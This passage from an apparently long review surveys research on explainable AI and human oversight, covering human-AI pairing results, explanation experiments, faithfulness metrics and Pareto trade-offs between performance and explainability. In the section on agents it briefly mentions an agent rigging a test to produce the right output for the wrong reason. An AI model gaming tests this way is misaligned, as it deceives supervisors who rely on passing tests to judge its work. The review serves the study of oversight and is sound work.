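*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

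Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds, because they grouped every kind of explanation together and results varied enormously between experiments. They also had too few studies to test whether explanations help with some types of AI and not with others.

Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The table gives examples cited by Vaccaro and colleagues or Bansal and colleagues, along with the beer reviews. The pairs working on income and nutrition had explanations, while the pair working on beer reviews had only the confidence figure.

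| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition of a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for autonomous systems because companies often automate a task once the machine does it better than people, which makes the supervisor the weaker partner in ordinary cases. She can still help if she has information the machine lacks or makes different mistakes, for example by recognising a shadow that the robot mistakes for a kerb.

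### Checking an answer without redoing the work

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked. Reading an explanation of a law question takes about as much effort as answering it, and many people therefore don't bother reading it. If the task were much harder but the explanation no harder to check, people should start checking.

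They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Each participant had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, where people could easily find the exit themselves, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance. It had no clear effect at 25 by 25 either. At 50 by 50 it reduced overreliance, since following a coloured line is much quicker than solving the maze. When the AI wrote out the same route as a list ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace step by step to check, they relied on wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation.

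In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer, though that is a very small group. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. An operator paid only for the number of deliveries may therefore do little checking, however good the explanations are.

Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposes that an explanation is useful only insofar as it lets a person verify the answer, a rule that fits these results. A route through a maze does this because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the words that most influenced a classifier doesn't let a person verify its answer, because the classifier can rely on sensible words and still be wrong. Fok adds that in most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

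Vasconcelos and colleagues also generated the maze explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which real explanations rarely guarantee. The delivery robot's network might mark the shadow in red exactly as it marks a real kerb. The operator can still catch the error, but she has to tell the two apart in the picture herself.

### Choosing explanations for a driver

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had participants direct a simulated self-driving car through a small city with roadblocks. At each junction, the car suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a map that highlighted parts of the view, or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

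In a first study, 30 people used explanations in three formats, which were sentences, highlighted maps and decision trees. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted maps, and they liked sentences best. Decision trees were the least popular and took the longest to read, but people using them were less likely to make consecutive mistakes. People did not perform best with the format they preferred.

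The second study, with 60 people, asked whether the car should adapt its format to the person. It kept one set of probabilities for the formats the person seemed to like, *d*_P, and another for the formats with which the person made fewer mistakes, *d*_T. The balanced version of the car picked a format according to

*d*_B = λ*d*_P + (1 − λ)*d*_T

A neural network estimated the probability that the person would turn the right way, and λ was that probability. When λ was 0.9, the car mostly followed preference, and when it was 0.1, the car mostly chose what had worked.

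When the car chose explanations by preference alone, people rated them better during the drive, but they accepted more wrong suggestions (p = 0.02) and took more unnecessary steps (p = 0.04) than with the balanced version. The balanced version did not differ significantly from one that considered only mistakes, or from one that always used sentences. This is some evidence against choosing explanations by preference alone, but there is no evidence that balancing preference with mistakes was better than considering only mistakes.

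The evidence is thin because Silva and colleagues tested several outcomes and only 12 people took part in the comparison with preference alone. Every participant received explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations were better than none. The researchers also paired wrong suggestions with irrelevant reasons, such as the weather, and trained participants to do the opposite when a reason was irrelevant. In practice, a car that misjudges a junction may still give a sensible reason.

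The balanced car also needed data on the correct turn to count mistakes and set λ. A car with that data could simply suggest the correct turn. Silva and colleagues propose getting this data from satellite navigation. That might work for choosing a route, but not for deciding whether an object is a shadow.

### Why this action and not that one

People often want to know why a machine did one thing instead of another, and a contrastive explanation answers only that question. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, generates such explanations for programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In his example, an office robot fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, one of which is that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The explanation of why it fetched its own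 card instead of borrowing one has two parts, that it had a card and that it prefers to use its own. As the full explanations grew longer across 1,000 randomly generated examples, the contrastive ones stayed about the same length.

Winikoff then showed people six scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. He analysed 104 responses. On a five-point scale, people trusted both machines about half a point more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In one scenario for each machine, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

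Since the machines were behaving correctly, the full explanations moved people towards underreliance, the opposite of what happened with the beer reviews. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. He also found that people didn't consistently prefer the contrastive version, perhaps because it sometimes ruled out an alternative they hadn't been considering. For example, someone might wonder why the robot flipped the pancake now, but be told why it used a spatula instead of tossing it.

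Participants in this study did not have to override the drone or use it to find a survivor, so the study measures trust, not how well people and the drone perform together. It does not test whether the shorter explanation also helps a rescue team when the drone is searching the wrong hillside.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight concerns conventional AI. Supervising a software agent is harder in one respect, because the agent can produce the right output for the wrong reason, for instance by rigging a test. Its supervisor therefore has to review both the output and how the agent produced it.

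People don't read an agent's own reasoning very critically. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read deliberately flawed chains of thought. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was faulty. Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect, because people assumed that the model had left out something too obvious to mention. This is a problem for the operator of an agent whose chain of thought is fluent but incomplete.

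Long explanations are also harder to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found chains of thought long and repetitive, and hard to follow when the model corrected itself. Some checked individual steps with a web search or against what they already knew, which meant redoing part of the work. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts instead, treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

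Recent work has not overturned the older results on overreliance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, concludes that explanations do not reliably help people tell good output from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines AI help more generally. Its test items included 122 difficult ones, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's suggestions made people much more accurate on the 46 but did not meaningfully help them on the 76. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. As with the apartment prices, people seem to benefit from forming their own view before seeing the machine's.

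### Time to intervene

An explanation that arrives too late is useless, even if it is quick to check. The experiments with reviews, law questions and the simulated car did not test the effect of late explanations. People spent about 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a law question, and the car's clock stopped while they decided.

A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in the four seconds a passenger might spend reading why it is changing lanes. For decisions this fast, an explanation has to come before or after the decision. The car can show its planned route before it sets off, or signal its next move through the way it drives, as robots do with legible motion. Afterwards, the passenger can learn from an explanation which situations the car handles badly, so that she takes over before the next one.

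Software agents are easier to pause, but pausing slows their work. If an agent runs 200 commands an hour and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to check each one, she needs 67 minutes to check an hour of its work. She could make the agent wait for each check, which would more than halve its speed, or check only some of the commands. Explanations that took five seconds to check would reduce the total to 17 minutes, provided they still exposed the agent's mistakes.

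## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Experiments like those with apartment prices and mazes show fairly directly whether an explanation helps people, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers have to repeat them for each new task. A researcher who wants to compare fifty versions of a heat map needs something quicker, so most measures of explanation quality are proxies.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. An application-grounded evaluation gives real users the real task, such as supervising a delivery robot on a street. A human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simpler task, such as predicting from photographs whether the robot will stop. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a proxy, such as the number of branches in a decision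 tree.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that a type of model is interpretable. They also accept proxies when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical. For application-grounded evaluations, they want researchers to check how well an explanation written by a person would have done; without that comparison, a small benefit can be mistaken for success.

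### Twelve properties

Researchers often skip the levels that involve people. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotes, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and 58% included some quantitative test. Only 22% tested the method on people, and 23% of those, or about one paper in twenty overall, used experts in the field. Anecdotes became less common over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

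Nauta and colleagues also divide explanation quality into twelve properties. What they call correctness is faithfulness.

| Property | Question | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the explanation reflect what the model did? | Delete the inputs it calls important |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Compare its predictions with the model's |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Compare two models with identical outputs |
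| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Change the input slightly |
| Contrastivity | Does it answer "why not?" or "what if?" | Check that different outputs get different explanations |
| Covariate complexity | Do its features mean anything to people? | Match them to labelled concepts |
| Compactness | How long is it? | Count its rules or features |
| Composition | Is it well presented? | Check how realistic generated text or images look |
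| Confidence | Does it include accurate probabilities? | Compare them with what happens |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | Estimate the cost of acting on it |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe? | Compare it with an expert's explanation |
| Controllability | Can the user correct or steer it? | Measure the improvement after feedback |

Correctness, which is whether an explanation matches what the network did, is easy to confuse with coherence, which is whether it matches what people expect. A heat map that marks the shadow in red looks wrong to an engineer who expects a kerb detector to respond to kerbs, but it is correct because the network did respond to the shadow. A map that marked a real kerb elsewhere in the picture would look better but be incorrect. Many of the papers that tested only one property tested coherence.

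Nauta and colleagues recommend combining tests to cover as many of the twelve properties as possible. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers, follows this scheme but covers only five: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. A computer can test all five without human participants.

### Size

The simplest measure is the size of the explanation, such as the number of rules in a list, the depth of a decision tree, or the number of features used. Short explanations are preferable because people can keep only so much in mind.

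Suppose two rule lists control the delivery robot equally well. One has four rules about statistical summaries of the laser scanner's signal, and the other has seven rules about the distance and height of the nearest object. The list with four scores better on rule count, but most operators couldn't use it. Size also doesn't measure truth, since a very short explanation can be false.

It also isn't obvious whether to count the size of the model or the length of what people see, and the two can rank systems differently. In Bell and colleagues' study, the random forest was far larger than the decision tree but gave people less to read.

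### Deleting the important inputs

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing the inputs marked as important in an explanation and measuring how much the output changes. This test suits feature attributions, which score each input by how much it contributed to the output. A heat map, for example, shows these scores for the parts of an image.

Suppose the robot's network is 95% confident that the shadow is a kerb. Two methods each produce a heat map. For each map, an engineer greys out four patches of the image one at a time, starting with the one ranked highest on the map, and reruns the network after each one to record its confidence. For comparison, she also greys out patches in random order.

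| Order of deletion | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 95% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 0.51 |
| Map B | 95% | 85% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Random | 95% | 90% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 0.13 |

Each row is a deletion curve. The score in the last column is the area over the curve:

score = (sum of the drops in confidence after each deletion) / (number of deletions + 1)

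For map A, the drops from the starting value are 0.35, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80. They add up to 2.55, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.51. Map A appears to be more faithful than map B, since the patches it ranked highest had more effect on the network's output. Researchers average this score over many images.

None of the street photographs used to train the network had grey squares painted on them, so its response to an image with one is unreliable. Its confidence may fall because the shadow is gone or because the image is now unlike the training photographs, and the curve doesn't distinguish between these causes. A grey square with a sharp lower edge might even look like a kerb.

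Each remedy has its own problem. A researcher can delete the top-ranked pixels from all the training images, train a new network on the result and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new network is then tested on the kind of images it was trained on, but it is not the network the engineer wants to understand, and the test can score only an explanation method as a whole, not the map for one image. A researcher can instead have a second network fill the gap with plausible pavement, but the score then also depends on how that network fills it. Nauta and colleagues add that even the outline of a deleted region can reveal what was in it.

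Deletion can also miss inputs that duplicate each other. If either edge of the shadow alone is enough for the network to detect a kerb, deleting one edge does not change the output, even though the network uses both.

### Other checks on faithfulness

One check that doesn't rely on deletion scrambles the network's weights at random. The explanation should then change, because the network it described has changed. Some heat maps barely change, because they mostly trace the outlines of objects in the picture. A faithful explanation must pass this check, but passing doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a map can change and still be wrong both before and after the scrambling.

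Another check is to test explanation methods on a model whose reasoning is already known. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, trained a logistic regression to predict deaths in hospital from doctors' notes, so they could see exactly which words drove a prediction. On one patient's notes, SHAP's list of top words differed from the true list by a single word. The list from LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one case, shared only two words with the true list. This is good evidence against LIME on such data, but weaker evidence for SHAP on neural networks, where the true list is unknown.

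When the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree distilled from a neural network, researchers often report fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model it explains. Nauta and colleagues classify fidelity as a test of completeness and warn against treating it as a test of correctness. The false rule about race that Rudin describes, for example, would have high fidelity.

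### Does the deletion score measure anything?

Nobody knows the true heat map for a neural network, so nobody can check directly whether a deletion score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. But researchers can check whether the score is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and an unreliable score can't be valid.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their reliability tests from psychology, where researchers have long checked whether different examiners agree about the same candidates. They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and applied four heat-map methods to all 10,000 test images. They also included an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using the network.

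The ranking of the methods depended on details that most papers omit. Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most important pixels first. A simple gradient-based method ranked first when they replaced those pixels with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. They also tried deleting the least important pixels first, which should barely change the network's confidence if the map is faithful. This reversed the ranking, with the edge detector now among the best methods and the gradient method last.

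Their partial explanation is that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing a patch of sky with an average colour removes little that the network needs. The edge detector therefore does well without using any information about the network.

They then asked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image. The statistic they used, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank because it consistently came near the bottom. So even if map A's method wins on average, an accident investigator with a single image can't assume it gave her the better map.

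Different measures of faithfulness also gave conflicting results. One alternative deletes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's score. Across images, this measure's correlation with the deletion score ranged from 0.34 for one heat-map method to zero for SHAP.

Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one data set, and they say their results show only that such measures can be unreliable. They recommend that anyone using a measure repeat the checks on their own model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the checks for this purpose.

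### Stability

If two photographs of the same pavement differ only by a slight change in the light, and the network gives the same output for both, we would expect much the same explanation. Naylor and colleagues measure this with a ratio called the local Lipschitz estimate:

instability = largest value of (change in the explanation / change in the input), over inputs close to the original

Suppose a heat map gives the shadow a score of 0.7 and the wall behind it 0.2. The light then changes by 0.1 on some scale, and the scores become 0.4 and 0.6. The distance between the two pairs of scores is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Dividing this by the change in light gives a ratio of 5, and a lower ratio is better. If the scores had moved only to 0.67 and 0.24, the distance would be 0.05 and the ratio 0.5.

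What counts as close is less clear for text. Naylor and colleagues gave each word in a document a 10% chance of being swapped for one of the ten words most similar to it, and discarded versions that were too far from the original. A different choice of distance could give a different score.

A more basic weakness of the measure is that an explanation can be perfectly stable because it is empty. A heat map that always colours every pixel the same shade of pink has zero instability. Conversely, a faithful explanation can score badly. If a slight change in the light flips the network's output from "kerb" to "clear path", the explanation ought to change abruptly too, but it will then be scored as unstable. Researchers therefore need to confirm that the model's output has stayed the same before they compare explanations.

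### When explanation methods disagree

An engineer who can't trust a faithfulness score may try several explanation methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always compared methods this way, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

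The data scientists paid little attention to the sizes of the scores, because different methods calculate them on different scales. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the outcome. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. One method lists bankruptcy, income and credit score as the top three reasons, and another lists credit score, bankruptcy and age. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 0.67. Neither shared feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. One interviewee had seen a worse case, in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

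The team then compared six methods on four data sets and a range of models, from logistic regression to deep networks, and found that their explanations often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

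If two explanation methods are supposed to answer the same question and they disagree, at least one explanation is incomplete or wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the explanations are right, since methods built on similar mathematics can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that the methods agree more often, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. This may be convenient for a bank that has to give one reason for each refusal, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the reason is right, because the model was trained to produce it.

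### What an attribution leaves open

Some of the trouble would remain even if everyone used the same method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, usually the average output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of their separate scores. Both properties seem desirable, and SHAP is the best-known method that has them.

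To illustrate the problem, suppose two banks approve loans based on income alone, and applicants are split equally among four incomes.

| Income | Bank A's score | Bank B's score |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| £30,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| £40,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| £50,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An applicant who earns £40,000 gets a score of 0.4 from both banks, which is 0.1 above the average. Income is the only feature, so any complete method has to give it an attribution of +0.1 in both cases. The explanation is the same even though a pay rise would raise her score to 0.6 at bank A and lower it to 0.1 at bank B.

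The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any attribution a feature might receive, and almost any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, some model combines the two. Someone who sees only the attribution and wants to know whether raising the feature would raise the output can do no better than guess. The proof requires a class of models, such as neural networks, that is flexible enough to include these cases. It doesn't show that the models people train behave as oddly as bank B's, but the applicant can't tell from the attribution which kind of model she is dealing with. She could find out by asking the bank to run its model again with an income of £50,000.

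*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions fail even on very simple models when features matter as a group. Suppose the robot's network detects a kerb only when a dark strip lies next to a bright one. Deleting either strip or both lowers its confidence by 80 points. If each strip gets a score of 80, the scores add up to 160, twice the true effect. If each gets 40, each score understates the effect of deleting that strip. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together, so that the pair of strips gets a single score of 80.

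### Testing people

Human-grounded tests avoid these problems by measuring what a person can do with an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two that need no real application. In forward simulation, which Bell and colleagues used to test simulatability, people predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, people are told the output and say what would need to change to produce a different one.

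Suppose operators who see heat maps correctly predict whether a robot will stop in 15 of 20 scenes, while a second group, guessing without heat maps, gets 13 right. The heat maps have added only two correct answers. Guessing is harder in counterfactual simulation, where operators predict what the robot would have done if the scene had been different. If the robot stopped at a shadow, an operator who says it would have kept going on a cloudy day has probably understood something about the shadow's effect.

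Researchers can also plant an error in a system and count how many people find it using the explanations. They might train a network to mistake shadows for kerbs, give its heat maps to ten engineers and ask what is wrong with it. This test is close to what engineers need explanations for, but it covers only the kinds of error the researchers thought of planting.

Some researchers object to using human participants to measure faithfulness. People tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method that accurately reports a network's strange reasoning may score lower than one that makes that reasoning look simpler and more familiar. The objection is strongest when researchers ask people which explanation they prefer. It is weaker when engineers have to find planted errors, because they succeed only if they are right about the network.

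### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are easier to run than tests, and psychologists know a good deal about how to design them. On the explanation satisfaction scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, people rate how far they agree that, for example, an explanation has enough detail or is useful for their goals. The System Causability Scale, by Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, covers the whole interface through which a system presents its explanations. People rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50, so someone who answers 4 throughout gives the system 0.8.

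These scales measure what people think of an explanation, which can differ from whether it helps them. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and trustworthy but made significantly better decisions with the other. Their ratings also didn't predict how well they performed.

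The Feature Understandability Scale is a questionnaire that measures how well people understand the features used in an explanation. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, note that an explanation such as "the loan was rejected because 'character' was too low" is useless to an applicant who doesn't know what the bank means by character. People rate each feature on eight or nine statements, depending on whether the feature is numerical or categorical, and the average is the feature's score. If "income" scored 4.5 out of 5 and "character" 2.5, a developer would have reason to build the model without "character". The scale complements a count of rules, which treats all features as equally clear.

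Rossberg and colleagues tried the scale on data about telephone customers who switch provider and on medical measurements that indicate whether someone smokes. They picked the ten most predictive features, kept the five that people understood best, and compared the resulting models with ones that used the five most predictive. They report that accuracy remained high. Because the developer changes the model itself, the explanation stays faithful to it.

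It isn't yet known whether people understand the new explanations better, because Rossberg and colleagues judged them by reading examples and left a test with users to later work. The scale records only how well people believe they understand a feature. Many applicants would say they understand "income" without knowing whether the bank counts it before or after tax. The volunteers who rated the features came through the researchers' own contacts, so they weren't necessarily the people who would receive the explanations.

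### Do cheap scores track what people think?

Schuff and colleagues compared automatic scores with people's ratings for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles. Each system gives an answer and picks out supporting sentences as its explanation. A public leaderboard ranks the systems by how closely their answers and sentences match those chosen by human annotators.

Schuff and colleagues took ten systems from the leaderboard and added five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with randomly chosen sentences. Five crowdworkers per system, 75 in all, each rated 25 answers. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. Scores for the answers did track whether people thought the answers were correct, but no score for the explanations matched any particular rating of them. In an earlier study of written explanations that they cite,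 the best of 11 automatic scores had a correlation of 0.39 with people's ratings. Those ratings weren't simply too noisy to predict, since two different human ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

The leaderboard's main score also became less informative over time. It had a moderate positive correlation with people's ratings among early entries, but a weak and sometimes negative one among later entries. Schuff and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people target it. The change could be chance, since there were only ten real systems spread over several years, but it is what we would expect if teams were competing for the top position.

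These results concern scores for overlap with a human annotator's choices, so they don't show that size, deletion curves or stability track people's understanding just as poorly. The ratings also reflect only how good an explanation seemed to people who couldn't tell whether it was faithful.

### Agents that take many steps

All the measures so far apply to explanations of a single output. A software agent may take fifty steps, and an explanation of any one step can be accurate without explaining the outcome. Suppose an airline's agent misreads a booking at step 4, writes down the wrong booking number, and cancels the wrong flight at step 12. A feature attribution for step 12 would correctly show that the agent relied on the number in its notes, but not that it had written the number down wrong at step 4.

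Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, therefore evaluate the whole execution trace, which is the log of everything the agent read, wrote and did. Their method works as follows:

1. Record the trace of each run, including every command and its result.
2. Give the trace to a language model, in this case GPT-5, with six rubrics. These cover whether the agent pursued the user's goal, stuck to a plan, chose suitable tools, used them correctly, kept track of the state of the task, and noticed and recovered from errors.
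3. Have the model mark each rubric as satisfied or violated, without telling it whether the run succeeded.
4. Compare how often failed and successful runs violated each rubric.

They applied this to 50 customer-service tasks for an imaginary airline. The clearest sign of failure was losing track of the state of the task, which happened in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The paper's main figure, a 49% reduction in the probability of success, is the relative size of that drop.

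The paper lists 28 successes and 22 failures, but its percentages for the rubrics work out only with 31 successes and 19 failures. With those counts, the main finding rests on 10 failed runs and 6 successful ones. With so few runs and six rubrics to compare, one rubric could easily stand out by chance. A second set of 33 web-browsing tasks had only two successes, too few for a comparison.

Some rubrics also flagged mistakes that didn't matter. GPT-5 reported incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempted more also made more small, recoverable mistakes. A supervisor who treated every violation as a warning would waste much of her time.

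Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that feature attributions can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they didn't apply attributions to the agent's individual steps. They trained a small model to predict success from the six rubric marks and used SHAP to explain that model. SHAP identified which violations were associated with failure on average, but it couldn't show where a particular run had gone wrong. The case against using attributions to explain single steps rests mostly on argument, though the example of the wrong booking suggests that the argument is sound.

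Using a language model as the judge makes it practical to evaluate thousands of traces, as it did for Google DeepMind's scores for legibility and coverage. But a judge can be wrong. People who read flawed chains of thought are easily satisfied by an answer they agree with, so it would be worth checking whether language models are too. Chaduvula and colleagues mention human and rule-based checks only as possible additions. People could mark a few dozen of the same traces to see how often they agree with GPT-5. For the airline's agent, a simple program could also compare the booking number in the agent's notes with the one in the airline's database after every step, which would catch the mistake at step 4 without a language model.

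## How are the available compromises computed?

Once a team has fixed one measure of performance and one of explainability, an algorithm can search for the best compromises. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, classify the methods by when people state their preferences. People can state them beforehand, for instance by weighting each goal, and get back a single option. They can also wait until the algorithm has found a set of efficient options, those on the Pareto frontier. In a third group of methods, they steer the search while it runs.

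### Weights and thresholds

The weighted-sum method picks the option that maximises

*w* × performance + (1 − *w*) × explainability

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. The threshold method solves a different problem:

maximise performance, subject to explainability ≥ ε

A team can repeat either method with other values of *w* or ε to collect more points on the frontier.

Suppose a company has three controllers for its delivery robot, each scored from 0 to 1 on both measures. The last four columns show the weighted sum for different values of *w*, with the best in bold.

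| Controller | Performance | Explainability | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.68 | *w* = 0.7 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.710 | **0.725** | **0.875** |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.770 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | **0.775** | **0.712** | 0.705 | 0.635 |

Controller B is efficient, because A is less explainable and C performs worse. Yet no weight selects B, because it beats A only if *w* is below 0.667 and beats C only if *w* is above 0.692. An explainability threshold of 0.40 does select B, because A falls below the threshold and C performs worse than B.

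On a chart, the straight line from A to C passes through an explainability of 0.52 at B's level of performance. B lies slightly below that line, so the frontier bends inward there. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls efficient points "unsupported" if no weighted sum can reach them.

Whether this matters depends on what the company wants. If it would always give up the same amount of performance for a given gain in explainability, one of A or C suits it better than B. It could also run A on four of every seven robots and C on the other three, and average 0.80 on performance and 0.52 on explainability, slightly better than B. But the operator of a robot running A would still have one that scores 0.20 on explainability. A company that needs every robot to score at least 0.40 on explainability has to use B or C.

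The planner that chose between an odd route and an explanation used a weighted sum, which could select any of the dispatcher's three routes, depending on α. If the park route had taken 14 minutes instead of 12, it would still have been efficient, but no value of α would have selected it. This problem is known in vehicle path planning. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) quotes a warning by Mitchell and Sastry that a weighted sum may miss a feasible path, although they had not had this problem in their own experiments. The paper adds that evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced points on the frontier.

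The threshold method takes more computing than the weighted sum. According to *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), it solves as many problems as there are goals to find each point, while the weighted sum solves one. The threshold method also needs a rule for ties, because if two controllers passed the threshold and scored 0.80 on performance, a program without one might return the less explainable controller.

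### Searching for the whole frontier at once

A person can compare every pair of three controllers, but not every pair of additive models that a team could fit to its data. For those, an evolutionary algorithm can approximate the frontier in a single run. It keeps a population of candidate models and makes new ones by altering or combining them. It then favours candidates that few others dominate and, among those, the ones in sparse parts of the frontier, which keeps the survivors spread out. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) applies NSGA-II, a standard algorithm of this kind, to additive models of Californian house prices, scoring each model on prediction error and a complexity penalty.

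An evolutionary algorithm can find options in a dent, but it can't prove that the options it keeps are efficient. Researchers often compare the results of such searches by their hypervolume. For two goals, each option covers the rectangle on the chart from a reference point up to its scores, and the hypervolume is the area that the options cover together. Measured from (0, 0), the three controllers have a hypervolume of 0.70. Without B it would be 0.64, so B adds 0.06 even though no weight selects it. As *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes, a larger hypervolume can mean that the options are better, more varied, or both.

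### A price on each leaf

Decision trees are simple enough for an exact search. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, look for the tree that minimises

error + λ × number of leaves

where error is the share of training examples the tree misclassifies. The penalty λ acts as a price, so at λ = 0.01 each additional leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error to pay for itself. The price also shortens the search. Hu and colleagues prove that at least 2λ of the training examples must reach every question in an optimal tree, so at this price the program can ignore any question that fewer than 2% of them would reach.

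The next table gives invented error rates for the best tree of each size, and the total of error and penalty at three penalty weights. All figures are in percentage points. At each weight, the best compromise is the tree with the lowest total.

| Leaves | Error | Price of 3 per leaf | Price of 1 | Price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | **26** | 22 | 21 |
| 3 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 19.5 |
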